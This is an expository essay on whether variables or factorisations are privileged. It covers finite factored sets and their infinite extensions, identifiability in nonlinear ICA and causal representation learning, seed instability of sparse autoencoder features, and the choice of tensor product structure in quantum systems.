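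On this view, asking for the true factorisation of two fair coins is like asking for the true pair of axes in that plane. When only one bit is fair, the probabilities determine number, which belongs to both factorisations, but not whether to pair it with colour or grue. When both are fair, the probabilities determine only the set of four equally likely worlds. Gaussian signals raise a similar problem for continuous variables. The comparison seems right to me for these small cases, but a general theory would need a counterpart to the eigenspace for every distribution.

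### Infinitely many tosses

Two variables can be independent without being orthogonal. With finitely many coins, this happens only in special distributions, such as when the coins are fair. With infinitely many coins, it can happen in every distribution that fits the factors.

Let the worlds be endless sequences of 0s and 1s, with one factor for each toss. Let X be whether every toss is 0, and Y whether every toss is 1. In a product distribution where toss i is 1 with probability pᵢ, the probability of all 0s times the probability of all 1s is the product of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over all the tosses. Each term is at most 1/4, so the product over the first n tosses is at most 1/4ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. At least one of the two sequences therefore has probability zero, so X or Y takes a single value with probability 1. Such a variable is independent of every other variable, so X and Y are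 independent in every product distribution.

But X and Y both depend on every toss, so they are not orthogonal. Garrabrant told Filan that someone checking for all 0s can stop at the first 1. This doesn't shorten the history, because we have to choose the factors in a history before we look at any of them.

Another question, whether the sequence contains only finitely many 1s, has no smallest history. We can answer it from the tosses after the hundredth, the thousandth or any other toss, because ignoring finitely many tosses never changes the answer. Each of these sets is sufficient, but no toss belongs to all of them, so their intersection is empty, and the empty set isn't sufficient. The chimera argument shows that the intersection of two sufficient sets is sufficient, and repeating it proves the same for any finite number of sets, but it doesn't extend to infinitely many.

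We could define the history as the intersection anyway. The question would then have an empty history and be orthogonal to itself, like a constant. This agrees with probability theory. By Kolmogorov's zero-one law, if the tosses are independent, any event that doesn't depend on any finite number of them has probability 0 or 1. The probability of infinitely many 1s is 1 with fair coins, and 0 if toss n is 1 with probability 1/2ⁿ. Garrabrant told Filan that he still disliked the definition. It also doesn't help with X and Y, whose histories contain every toss.

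He considered two other definitions. Under the first, two variables are orthogonal if each has a sufficient set and the two sets share no factor. The second merges factors until only finitely many are left, then applies the finite theory. He preferred the second because he conjectured that it would satisfy all five rules for orthogonality.

Garrabrant wants an infinite theory mainly to handle continuous time. A causal graph connects each variable to its direct causes, but in continuous time there is no last moment before an event. His relation "before" resembles ancestry rather than parenthood, so it doesn't need such a moment.

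### Restricting the variables

*Countably Factored Spaces* (2021), an online follow-up to Garrabrant's work, solves the problem by admitting fewer variables. It requires the worlds to form a compact metrizable space. Roughly, this means we can measure the distance between any two worlds, and finitely many patches of any chosen size cover all of them. Endless sequences of coin tosses qualify if we count two sequences as close when they agree on a long initial stretch. Such a space can have at most countably many factors.

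A partition counts as a variable only if any two of its values have neighbourhoods that don't overlap (the Hausdorff property). The question "Is every toss 0?" fails this test. Sequences with a single 1 that comes later and later approach the sequence of all 0s, but the answer is "no" for each of them and "yes" for the all-0 sequence. The question "Are there finitely many 1s?" also fails, because we can approximate any sequence by copying its first n tosses and filling the rest with 0s.

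Each of the remaining variables has a history. Suppose every set in a shrinking sequence of sets of factors is sufficient for such a variable. As in the chimera argument, we build a mixed world for each set by taking one world's values on that set and another world's values everywhere else. The variable has the same value in each mixed world as in the first world. The mixed worlds converge to the mixture for the intersection of the sets. If an admissible variable has the same value in all the worlds of a convergent sequence, it also has that value in the limit, so the intersection is also sufficient.

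The restriction excludes more than the troublesome examples. On coin sequences, every admissible yes-or-no question depends on only finitely many tosses. "When does the first 1 appear?" is admissible if we count "never" as an answer, but "Does a 1 ever appear?" is not, although it is a coarser version of the same question. This is awkward for a theory that Garrabrant developed largely to handle coarse and detailed variables together.

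What we can learn is similarly restricted, because we may condition only on closed sets, which contain all their own limits. Under these restrictions, the five rules hold, and orthogonal variables are independent in every fitting distribution. The converse remained unproved, because the polynomials in Garrabrant's proof become uncountable sums of infinite products. *Countably Factored Spaces* also reports that Daniel Filan separately extended all the finite results, including the full theorem, to countable sets of worlds. Those sets can have only finitely many factors, since infinitely many would produce uncountably many worlds.

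### Ignoring events of probability zero

In *A Theory of Structural Independence*, Matthias G. Mayer keeps the variables that the topological approach excludes and instead ignores differences that have probability zero. He submitted a version of the work as a Master's thesis at the University of Bonn and revised the paper in April 2025. He starts with a reference distribution and a possibly infinite family of independent variables, which act as the factors. X, Y and Z can be any variables that these factors determine. He then considers every distribution that keeps the factors independent and assigns probability zero to the same events as the reference distribution.

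In the finite theory, we find a conditional history separately for each value of Z. This doesn't work if Z is continuous, because each value then usually has probability zero. Mayer instead uses a rule that selects a set of factors in each world based only on the value of Z. For example, let Z be the first toss, and let X be the second toss if Z is 0 and the third if Z is 1. The history of X given Z then contains only the second toss in worlds where Z is 0, and only the third in worlds where Z is 1.

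His definitions are as follows:

- A rule *disintegrates* Z if the factors it selects are independent of all the other factors given Z.
- A rule *generates* X given Z if it disintegrates Z, and the selected factors together with Z determine X, except perhaps on an event of probability zero.
- The history of X given Z is the smallest rule that generates X given Z.
- X and Y are *structurally independent* given Z if, for each factor, the event that both histories contain it has probability zero.

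The first definition requires independence in every distribution under consideration, but Mayer proves that checking the reference distribution is enough. The definition replaces the rectangle condition of the finite theory. Mayer gives a counterexample showing that the two are not equivalent in general.

To prove that a smallest rule exists, Mayer first shows that if two rules both generate X, then so do the factors they share. Suppose we know Z and the shared factors. The remaining factors of the first rule are then independent of the remaining factors of the second. Either group is enough to determine X, so X is independent of itself. X must therefore be constant, so Z and the shared factors determine it. A similar argument covers infinite sequences of shrinking rules, where the finite theory fails.

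This also resolves the difficult questions about coin sequences. "Are there finitely many 1s?" has an empty history because the answer is certain. The history of "Is every toss 0?" depends on the reference distribution. If the coins are fair, the history is empty. If toss n is 1 with probability 1/2ⁿ, the probability of all 0s is about 0.29, and the history contains every toss. But the probability of all 1s is then zero, so "Is every toss 1?" has an empty history and the two questions are structurally independent, as they should be.

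Mayer's main theorem is that X and Y are structurally independent given Z exactly when they are independent given Z in every distribution under consideration. One direction follows almost directly from the definitions. For the other, he can't use polynomials, so he examines what happens when the probabilities of a single factor change.

The argument is easiest to follow without Z. Let P and Q be two distributions that differ only in one factor. Their average also keeps the factors independent. Let A be an event about X and B an event about Y. If A and B are independent under P, under Q and under the average, then a little algebra gives

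(P(A) − Q(A)) × (P(B) − Q(B)) = 0.

So changing one factor's probabilities can alter the probability of at most one of A and B. Mayer uses this to prove that each factor is irrelevant to X or to Y, and that the factors irrelevant to a variable are exactly those outside its history.

The theorem covers fewer distributions than it might seem to. If the reference distribution makes infinitely many tosses fair, the theorem doesn't cover a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The reference distribution gives probability 1 to half the tosses being heads in the long run, while the biased coin's distribution gives this probability 0. The theorem lets us change any finite number of tosses as much as we like, but not give every toss the same small bias. Mayer suggests removing the reference distribution as future work.

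Mayer uses the theory to infer a causal direction in a toy example, but he doesn't offer a general way to find the factors from data. He takes the independent family as given, though there can be more than one for the same reference distribution. With fair ink, number and colour are an independent family, and so are number and grue. Number is structurally independent of colour but not of grue if we choose the first family, and of grue but not of colour if we choose the second.

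## Mixed signals and the recovery of hidden variables

Two people talk at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a different mix of the two voices, and we want to recover the voices from the recordings without knowing where anyone stood. Engineers call this the cocktail party problem. As with the coloured number and its four worlds, we are asking which of all the variables we could compute from the data produced it, but here the variables are continuous.

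If the microphones simply add the voices, the recordings at each moment are

x₁ = a·s₁ + b·s₂ and x₂ = c·s₁ + d·s₂,

where s₁ and s₂ are the voices and the other letters are unknown numbers that depend on the room. *Independent component analysis* searches for a transformation of the recordings whose outputs are independent of each other. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, stress that finding independent outputs is not the same task as finding the true sources. The outputs are sure to be the sources only if the model is *identifiable*, which means that two different sets of sources and mixing rules never produce the same distribution of recordings, apart from some harmless ambiguities.

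### When the mixing is linear

The model is identifiable when each microphone records a weighted sum of the voices. Suppose we apply an invertible linear transformation to independent variables, at most one of which is Gaussian (has a bell-shaped distribution). If the results are also independent, the transformation has only reordered and rescaled the variables. So any linear unmixing that makes the outputs independent has recovered the voices, up to order and scale. This theorem comes from Pierre Comon's *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (1994), and *Uniqueness of real and complex linear independent component analysis revisited* (Theis, 2004) gave a simpler proof.

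The order of the voices remains unknown because nothing in the recordings marks one as the first. Their scale is also unknown, because a voice twice as loud but picked up half as strongly would produce the same recordings. Neither ambiguity would trouble a variable non-realist, since doubling a voice's volume doesn't change the information it carries.

To see why Gaussians are an exception, we can rotate two sources by 45 degrees:

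y₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and y₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2.

If s₁ and s₂ are independent Gaussians with mean zero and equal variance, their joint density depends only on s₁² + s₂², the squared distance from the origin. Rotation by any angle preserves this distance, so the rotated variables y₁ and y₂ have the same joint density and are independent too.

Now let s₁ and s₂ be uniform between −1 and 1. Their possible values fill a square, and the rotation stands the square on one corner. When y₁ is 0, y₂ can be anything from −1.41 to 1.41, but when y₁ is 1.2, y₂ must lie between −0.21 and 0.21. The rotated variables are uncorrelated but not independent, so an observer can tell that the rotation has mixed the sources.

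Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give a short proof for sources with smooth densities. With two sources, we first rescale them to equal variance and remove any correlation between the recordings, which leaves only a rotation (or reflection) by some angle θ. If the recordings were then independent, the logarithm of their joint density would be a function of the first plus a function of the second, and its mixed second derivative would be zero. For a rotation, that derivative is

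cos θ × sin θ × (L₁″(s₁) − L₂″(s₂)),

where L₁ and L₂ are the logarithms of the sources' densities. It is zero everywhere in two cases. Either θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, which only swaps the sources or flips their signs, or L₁″ and L₂″ are the same constant, which makes both sources Gaussian.

With more sources, the proof depends on whether a certain matrix has distinct eigenvalues. Gaussian sources make all the eigenvalues equal, so any set of perpendicular axes can serve as eigenvectors. A commenter's comparison of fair coins to eigenvectors is therefore literally true here.

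Quantities that add up many small independent influences come out nearly Gaussian, so this exception is common in practice and hard to dismiss as a coincidence in the way Garrabrant dismisses fair bits. For the same reason, a mixture tends to be closer to Gaussian than its ingredients, so engineers can try to recover the ingredients by looking for the combination of recordings that is furthest from Gaussian.

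### Which of two variables is the cause

Comon's theorem also helps identify causal direction. Suppose x₁ causes x₂ by the rule x₂ = b·x₁ + e, where the noise e is independent of x₁. We can always fit the reverse rule, x₁ = c·x₂ + e′, and choose c so that e′ and x₂ are uncorrelated. But x₂ and e′ are both mixtures of x₁ and e, so they can't be independent unless x₁ and e are both Gaussian. Otherwise, only the true direction leaves noise that is independent of the presumed cause.

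Hyvärinen and colleagues describe how LiNGAM (Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model) extends this to any number of variables whose causal graph has no loops. Assuming linear, non-Gaussian relationships makes it possible to infer the direction of causation between two correlated variables, which Pearl's method cannot do. In Garrabrant's terms, x₁ and e are the factors, and x₁ is strictly before x₂ because the history of x₂ contains both.

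### When the mixing is non-linear

Real microphones distort loud sounds, so the recordings may be nonlinear functions of the voices rather than weighted sums. If we allow every smooth, invertible mixing function, the uniqueness disappears.

We can show this by building a second independent pair. Let the two voices, s₁ and s₂, be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let T be their total. Let R be the rank of the first voice among all moments with the same total, as a fraction from 0 to 1. For example, when the total is 0.8, the first voice is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.8, so a value of 0.2 has rank 0.25. When the total is 1.6, the first voice must be between 0.6 and 1, so a value of 0.9 has rank 0.75. R is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the total is, so it is independent of T. We then replace T with U, its rank among all totals.

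| s₁ | s₂ | Total T | U | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

U and R are independent and uniform, like the voices, and together they determine both voices. But each depends on both speakers. Someone with only the recordings can't tell whether the sources were s₁ and s₂ or U and R. Garrabrant's definition requires a finite set of worlds, and this set is infinite, but otherwise each pair is a factorisation in his sense, and the probabilities fit both.

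Hyvärinen and colleagues trace this construction to Georges Darmois in 1952. We could have started from almost any other smooth function of the voices instead of the total. *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1999) shows that an unrestricted mixing function always leaves infinitely many solutions. It also shows that, under some further assumptions, the solution is unique up to a rotation when there are two sources and the mixing function is conformal, meaning that it preserves angles.

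Gresele and colleagues suggest a milder restriction, that the speakers didn't choose their positions to suit one another. They formalise this by requiring small changes in different voices to produce perpendicular shifts in the space of recordings. This excludes Darmois's construction and many other counterexamples, but they don't claim that it guarantees uniqueness in general.

The construction is also a problem for any attempt to apply Garrabrant's inference to continuous variables. Suppose taller people tend to be heavier, and let Z be a person's weight rank among people of the same height. Z is independent of height by design. If a given weight always ranks lower among taller people, weight and Z together determine height. Garrabrant's proof about number and grue then implies that height is strictly before weight. But we can also rank people by height among those of the same weight, and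 the same proof then implies that weight is strictly before height.

Finite sets mostly avoid this problem, because usually none of their partitions has the required independence. A continuous version would have to exclude variables like Z, which are defined using the distribution, just as a split at the median is.

### Learning separate factors without labels

In the 2010s, many machine learning researchers hoped that neural networks could discover the basic variables behind images without labels for them. A network trained on pictures of simple shapes, for example, might learn one number for size, another for position and another for orientation. Researchers called this a disentangled representation. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) tested that hope in theory and in practice in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*.

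They proved that for any two or more independent continuous variables, infinitely many invertible transformations leave the distribution unchanged but make every new variable depend on every old one. The proof converts each variable to its rank and each rank to a Gaussian value, applies the rotation from the linear case, and then reverses the conversions. A method given only the images can't distinguish the original variables from the transformed ones, so it has to rely on assumptions about both the model and the data.

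The experiments covered more than 12,000 models, trained on seven sets of images with six methods, six strengths of the penalty that encourages separate factors, and 50 random seeds (the arbitrary numbers that fix a network's starting state). The models were scored with six measures that require knowledge of the true variables. On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the seed.

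The researchers also found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. When they took settings that had worked well on one data set and measure and tried them on a different data set and measure, the result was at least as good as a random choice in 54.9% of trials.

These experiments tested the methods of 2018 on images of simple objects. The theorem is more durable, but it applies to data with no further structure. Hyvärinen and colleagues also point out that the standard models of the time assumed Gaussian hidden variables, which brings back even the rotation problem that linear methods had solved.

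### Information that restores uniqueness

Dependence over time makes the sources much easier to recover. Suppose each voice has its own rhythm, so its loudness now helps to predict its loudness a moment later. The two voices are then independent of each other across every delay as well as at the same moment. U and R generally fail this stricter test, because each depends on both voices and so helps to predict the other's next value. Hyvärinen and Morioka proved in 2017, in work that Hyvärinen and colleagues review, that strong enough dependence over time makes the sources unique, up to their order and a monotonic transformation of each (one that always increases or always decreases).

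A source whose variance changes between known time periods can serve the same purpose, though the simplest such models recover only the square of each source. More generally, researchers use an auxiliary variable, such as a time stamp or a class label, that changes the sources' distributions. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) credits this approach with resolving the non-uniqueness.

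A sparsity assumption can replace the auxiliary variable. If each source affects only some of the recordings, a false source that blends several true ones will usually affect more recordings than a true source does. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) uses this idea to recover the sources up to order and an invertible transformation of each. The idea wouldn't help at our cocktail party, where both microphones pick up both speakers.

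All these methods assume independent sources. *Causal representation learning* drops this assumption and looks for hidden variables that may cause one another, along with the graph that connects them. According to *Concept Modulation Models* (2026), researchers have used interventions, shifts between environments, sequences in time, paired observations from before and after a change, and several simultaneous views of the same thing.

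*A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes two common levels of success. In the stronger case, each recovered variable corresponds to one true variable, up to order and an invertible change of scale. In the weaker case, only blocks of variables correspond, and the variables inside a block may remain mixed.

An example shows what interventions add. Suppose sunshine affects both the temperature of a greenhouse and the growth of its plants, and temperature also affects growth. Let "sunheat" be temperature plus some multiple of the hours of sunshine. If the relationships are linear, we can replace temperature with sunheat, and only the coefficients change. Sunshine still affects sunheat, and both still affect growth. Both descriptions would still fit even if we compared greenhouses in which every one of these relationships has a different strength.

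A thermostat that holds the temperature steady in any weather lets us distinguish temperature from sunheat, because temperature then no longer depends on sunshine but sunheat still does. Researchers call this a hard intervention because it cuts a variable off from its causes.

The theorems follow the same pattern. The guarantee for linear models in *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) requires at least as many environments as hidden variables, and some variables may still remain mixed with their direct causes, as in the greenhouse. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) reviews what different interventions achieve. In a linear causal model, one hard intervention on each variable identifies the variables up to scale, as well as the graph. Weaker interventions can leave each variable mixed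 with its direct causes, in which case we learn which variables are upstream of others but not which are direct causes.

*Beyond identifiability* (2026) proves that, under its modelling assumptions, hidden variables can be recovered up to order and scale from a number of environments proportional to the logarithm of the number of variables. Each intervention may act on several variables at once, and experimenters don't need to know which ones. No method could work with a number that grows more slowly, because experimenters need logarithmically many interventions even when they can observe all the variables.

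However, interventions can themselves bring in assumptions about the variables. A programmed thermostat could lower the temperature as the sunshine increased, keeping sunheat constant. If we counted this as a hard intervention on a single variable, the same reasoning would favour sunheat over temperature.

*Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) shows that, for interventions that each act on one variable, knowing which of them share a target is equivalent to knowing all the targets, apart from the variables' names. So an experimenter who can sort interventions by target already knows a lot about how to divide the system into variables.

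These theorems also assume that hidden variables of the right kind produced the data. We can use them to learn when we could find such variables and what would remain ambiguous, but not whether a system has them. So someone who doubts that there is a correct set of causal variables can accept all the proofs.

### Whether a neural network has privileged features

Neural networks are a good test case because researchers can observe every part and repeat an experiment as often as they like. The obvious variables are the neurons, each of which outputs a number. But Garrabrant compared neurons to grue, and told Filan that a "preferred basis" might break the network's computation into more independent parts. Filan objected that finding good concepts is a different problem from finding the concepts a system uses. He also found existing methods for choosing combinations of neurons rather ad hoc.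 Garrabrant didn't expect anyone to apply his mathematics directly, and offered it as a proof of concept.

The most popular tool for this search is now the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions in the space of neuron outputs. It rewrites each pattern of outputs as a sum of only a few of these directions, called features. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that this kind of dictionary learning closely resembles independent component analysis, except that it allows noise and more components than measurements.

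If a network had one privileged set of features, we might hope to find it from any random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their seeds. On one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with about 131,000 features each had only 30% of them in common. The overlap depended on the autoencoder's design, and one older type was more stable than the state-of-the-art type. They conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the network's activity rather than a list of what it truly uses.

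*PhysSAE* (2026) takes a similar view of networks that solve equations from physics. It trains three autoencoders on each network and pairs up their features by direction. When the average similarity is as low as about 0.35 (identical directions would score 1), it interprets the sets of features as different but equally valid decompositions.

The features an autoencoder finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones and found that some carried information the smaller ones had missed. When they trained an autoencoder on another autoencoder's dictionary, features often split into combinations of features from a smaller dictionary. So the small dictionaries are incomplete, and the features in the large ones are not basic. Leask and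 colleagues recommend either looking for basic units in some other way or choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

Instability across seeds is weaker evidence against privileged features than it looks, because the training may simply fail to find them. There are conditions under which the true features are recoverable:

- *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an autoencoder can recover them fully when they are so sparse that almost never more than one is active at a time, but finds that recovery fails in general.
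- *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves identifiability even when nobody knows the number of features, provided that each data point contains few of them and some further conditions hold.

Nobody knows whether real networks meet such conditions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that unique recovery generally requires dictionary directions that are not too similar, and that researchers don't understand well whether autoencoders learn such dictionaries. It also argues that the usual, nearly linear encoder is too simple to compute the solutions that the uniqueness theorems describe. If larger dictionaries kept splitting features even after better training, it would be harder to attribute Leask and colleagues' results to a failure of the autoencoder.

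The best evidence for some privileged structure comes from *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026). Across many seeds, models and dictionary sizes, the features that recurred carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the network's activity and preserve its predictions. The unstable features had little effect individually, and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text. But different seeds produced different directions within the same low-dimensional subspace, so the unstable features were not just noise. In an artificial example with known features, the autoencoders could recover the subspace but not the individual directions.

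This resembles the case of equal eigenvalues. If the result holds generally, some of a network's features would be privileged individually, and others only as a group. For the grouped features, the most we could achieve would be block-by-block recovery, the weaker form of success in causal representation learning.

However, features with similar directions may still have different roles. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore matches features across seeds and checks whether removing either feature in a pair has the same effect on the output. In DINOv2, an image-processing network, the share of pairs that pass this test rises from layer 6 to layer 11. It is still unknown whether the share keeps rising towards the output, or whether it rises at all in networks with other training objectives.

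## A quantum system and its division into parts

Physicists usually describe a quantum system by starting with its parts, such as two particles or a row of atoms, and combining them into one space of possible states. Some physicists have instead started with the space of states, and perhaps the law by which states change, and asked whether anything singles out one division into parts.

### Two qubits

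A *qubit* is a quantum system whose standard measurement has two possible results, 0 and 1. Two qubits have four joint results: 00, 01, 10 and 11. A state of the pair assigns each result a complex number called an amplitude, and the square of the amplitude's size is the probability of that result. For example, the state (00 + 11)/√2 gives 00 and 11 a probability of 1/2 each. The possible states of the pair make up a four-dimensional *Hilbert space*.

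The *tensor product* is the operation that combines the two qubits' separate spaces into this larger one. If each qubit has a state of its own, we multiply their amplitudes to get those of the joint results, and the outcome is a product state. Every other state is *entangled*. To test a state, we compare the amplitude of 00 times that of 11 with the amplitude of 01 times that of 10. The two products are equal only for product states. For (00 + 11)/√2 they are 1/2 and 0, so it is entangled. (The test for whether number and colour are independent has the same form, with probabilities in place of amplitudes.)

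A *tensor product structure* is a way of treating a Hilbert space as the tensor product of smaller ones. It corresponds to a factorisation of a set of worlds, with one dimension for each world. Neither a seven-dimensional space nor a set of seven worlds can be split into smaller factors, because seven is prime.

Zanardi, Lidar and Lloyd (2004), in *Quantum tensor product structures are observable-induced*, show how much depends on the division. They take four entangled states known as the Bell states:

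| | Plus | Minus |
|---|---|---|
| Same | (00 + 11)/√2 | (00 − 11)/√2 |
| Different | (01 + 10)/√2 | (01 − 10)/√2 |

We can treat the row and the column as two new qubits, "sameness" and "sign". The Bell states are then product states by definition. Some states that were product states in the original qubits become entangled in the new ones, and other states keep their classification.

| State | Divided into first and second qubit | Divided into sameness and sign |
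|---|---|---|
| 00 | product | product |
| (00 + 11)/√2 | entangled | product |
| (00 + 10)/√2 | product | entangled |
| (00 + 01 − 10 + 11)/2 | entangled | entangled |

In the third row, for example, the second qubit is definitely 0 and the first is an equal mixture of 0 and 1. The amplitudes of the Bell states are 1/2 for three of them and −1/2 for "different, minus", so the two products in the test are −1/4 and 1/4. (Zanardi and colleagues write that 00, 01, 10 and 11 become entangled too. In fact each is a product state under both divisions, since 00 is "same" combined with an equal mixture of plus and minus. Their general point survives.)

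Whether an operation can entangle the parts also depends on the division. Exchanging the two original qubits can't entangle them. But the exchange multiplies the amplitude of "different, minus" by −1 and leaves the other three Bell states unchanged, so it can entangle sameness with sign.

Liu and Sun prove in *On the relative quantum entanglement with respect to tensor product structure* that if the number of dimensions isn't prime, every state is a product state under some division. So whether a state is entangled depends on the choice of parts.

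### How many divisions there are

Four worlds have only three factorisations into two bits, but a four-dimensional Hilbert space has a continuous range of divisions into two qubits. For any two of these divisions, some unitary transformation, the quantum counterpart of reshuffling the worlds, turns one into the other. Specifying such a transformation takes 4² = 16 real numbers.

Some of these transformations leave the division unchanged. Transforming one qubit alone takes three numbers, not counting an overall phase, which has no physical effect. Two qubits and one phase therefore take 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 numbers, so the divisions form a family with 16 − 7 = 9 dimensions. In general, for n parts with d dimensions each, the transformations that respect a division have n(d² − 1) + 1 adjustable numbers (Stoica (2024), *Does the Hamiltonian determine the tensor product structure and the 3d space?*).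 For three qubits this is 10 out of 64, which leaves a 54-dimensional family of divisions.

As with a bare set, nothing in the space itself favours any member of the family.

### Accessible observables

Zanardi and colleagues argue that the right division depends on what experimenters can do. Suppose the experimenters have several collections of observables, which here include both quantities they can measure and interactions they can adjust. The collections define a division if they meet three conditions:

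- The experimenters can control the observables in each collection.
- Observables from different collections commute, which means that the order in which they act makes no difference.
- Together, the collections generate every observable of the system.

Zanardi and colleagues prove that any collections meeting these conditions induce a tensor product structure, with one part for each collection.

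Their example is a proposed quantum computer that stores qubits in the spins of single electrons. Adjusting the coupling between two spins can be easier than controlling one spin alone, which can favour a division like sameness and sign. The division can change during an experiment as the experimenters turn some controls up and others down. *Geometric Quantum Computation* (2025) still uses this criterion to distinguish a physically meaningful division from a purely formal one.

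The criterion works well in a laboratory, where the available controls are a matter of fact. But experimenters who can control each qubit separately and also entangle the two can produce every possible transformation. Zanardi and colleagues concede that both divisions are then arguably available. The criterion also does not determine a division of the universe as a whole, because nobody outside the universe is operating the controls.

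### Local interactions

The *Hamiltonian* is the operator that represents a system's energy and determines how its state changes. It can be used as a criterion for dividing the system into parts without referring to experimenters. If we have no preferred way of writing Hamiltonians down, we can distinguish them only by their *spectrum*, the list of energy levels.

Cotler, Penington and Ranard (2017), in *Locality from the Spectrum*, look for divisions in which the Hamiltonian is local, meaning that only small groups of parts interact directly, such as pairs or neighbours in a chain. Most Hamiltonians have no such division. Ten qubits have 1,024 energy levels, but a Hamiltonian with only pairwise interactions has 436 adjustable numbers, so it can't reproduce most lists of 1,024 levels.

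Cotler and colleagues therefore ask whether a Hamiltonian that does have a local division has only one. They call a second, inequivalent local division a *dual*, and prove two theorems about any chosen class of local Hamiltonians on a system of fixed size:

- If a single typical Hamiltonian in the class has no duals arbitrarily close to its original division, then almost all Hamiltonians in the class have finitely many duals.
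- If almost all have finitely many, then almost all have the same number. (For technical reasons this theorem also counts some duals that describe no physical system.)

So a single suitable example without duals would prove that almost all Hamiltonians in its class have none. "Almost all", or "generic", means that the exceptions have measure zero within the class, much like the coincidences that Garrabrant excludes by assuming general position. The first proof uses the fact that a polynomial that is nonzero at one point is nonzero almost everywhere.

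A computer calculation for ten qubits with pairwise interactions supports the claim that there are only finitely many duals. The evidence that there are none covers only chains of six qubits in which every neighbouring pair interacts in the same way. Cotler and colleagues generated 1,000 random Hamiltonians of this kind and searched for others with the same spectrum. Each time, they found only the original or an equivalent version of it. This is good evidence but not a proof, and they only conjecture that the result holds for larger systems.

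One exception is the Ising model, a row of spins that interact with their neighbours and with a magnetic field. We can replace the spins with new qubits, each with an observable that records whether two neighbouring spins agree. The Hamiltonian then has the same form, apart from terms at the ends of the row, but with the strengths of the field and the interaction swapped. Both divisions are local. Whether two spins agree is an XOR, so in this model the counterpart of grue is as good a variable as the counterpart of colour. The Ising model is also among the most studied in physics, so exceptions of measure zero can still be important.

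A different difficulty is that the observables of electrons and other fermions at separate places don't generally form a strict tensor product. The same is true of the gauge theories that describe the fundamental forces. Cotler and colleagues suggest a looser structure for these cases, but it is not yet known whether this structure is unique. Carral, Garay and Vidotto (2023), in *On the tensorial structure of general covariant quantum systems*, also warn that letting the Hamiltonian determine the division can have questionable consequences.

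### Classical behaviour

The physicists Sean Carroll and Ashmeet Singh want to derive the division because they work within the many-worlds interpretation. On this view the world is a single quantum state that changes according to a Hamiltonian, and its branches separate when a system becomes entangled with its environment. The basic theory doesn't include a division into system and environment. Carroll and Singh (2020), in *Quantum Mereology*, propose to choose the one under which the system behaves most like an everyday object. They look for two features:

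- *Robustness*: some states of the system stay nearly unentangled with the environment.
- *Predictability*: if some quantity, such as position, starts with a nearly definite value, that value doesn't spread out much.

The simplest interaction shows where robustness comes from. Let the interaction be λ × A × B, where λ is its strength, A is an observable of the system and B is one of the environment. If the two start unentangled, their entanglement after a short time t is about

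2λ²t² × (variance of A) × (variance of B),

as measured by what is called linear entropy. If the system starts with a definite value of A, the variance of A is zero and no entanglement appears at this order. An observable like A is called a *pointer observable*, after the pointer on a measuring instrument.

It might seem enough to choose the division with the weakest interaction. But Max Tegmark proved that this leads to a division based on the energy levels, and argued that the parts then don't behave classically. Carroll and Singh's procedure instead gives every division a score:

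1. Separate the Hamiltonian into terms for the system, terms for the environment and the interaction. Find the product of a system observable and an environment observable that comes closest to commuting with the interaction. This is the candidate pointer observable.
2. Prepare one starting state for each of its values on the system. The system is sharply concentrated around that value, and the environment is in an equal superposition of all the values of its own observable.
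3. For each starting state, calculate how quickly the system becomes entangled and how quickly the pointer value spreads. Both are expressed as the initial growth of an entropy.
4. Take the larger of the two numbers, and average it over the starting states.
5. Choose the division with the lowest average.

The sizes of the system and the environment have to be fixed in advance. For most Hamiltonians, even the best division scores badly, because a typical interaction contains many terms that don't commute with one another, so no observable is a good pointer.

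Carroll and Singh say they are looking for the most useful division, by which they mean one that allows a nearly classical description. Someone dividing the system for another purpose, such as building a quantum computer, could reasonably choose a different division.

### Stoica's argument

Stoica argues that no method of this kind can produce a unique division. He is arguing against the thesis that a Hilbert space, a Hamiltonian and a state give rise to everything else about the world, including space and its division into parts.

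Suppose first that a method uses only the Hamiltonian to choose a division. Some unitary transformations leave the Hamiltonian unchanged. Applying one of them to the chosen division gives a division that is related to the Hamiltonian in the same way, so nothing in the Hamiltonian favours the original. The choice can be unique only if every unitary transformation that preserves the Hamiltonian also preserves the division.

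Counting shows that this is impossible. With two qubits, we can change the phase of each of the four energy levels separately. These changes preserve the Hamiltonian, commute with one another and have four adjustable numbers. Transformations that commute with one another and preserve a given division into two qubits have at most three, so some of the phase changes must alter that division. For ten qubits, the numbers are 1,024 and 11.

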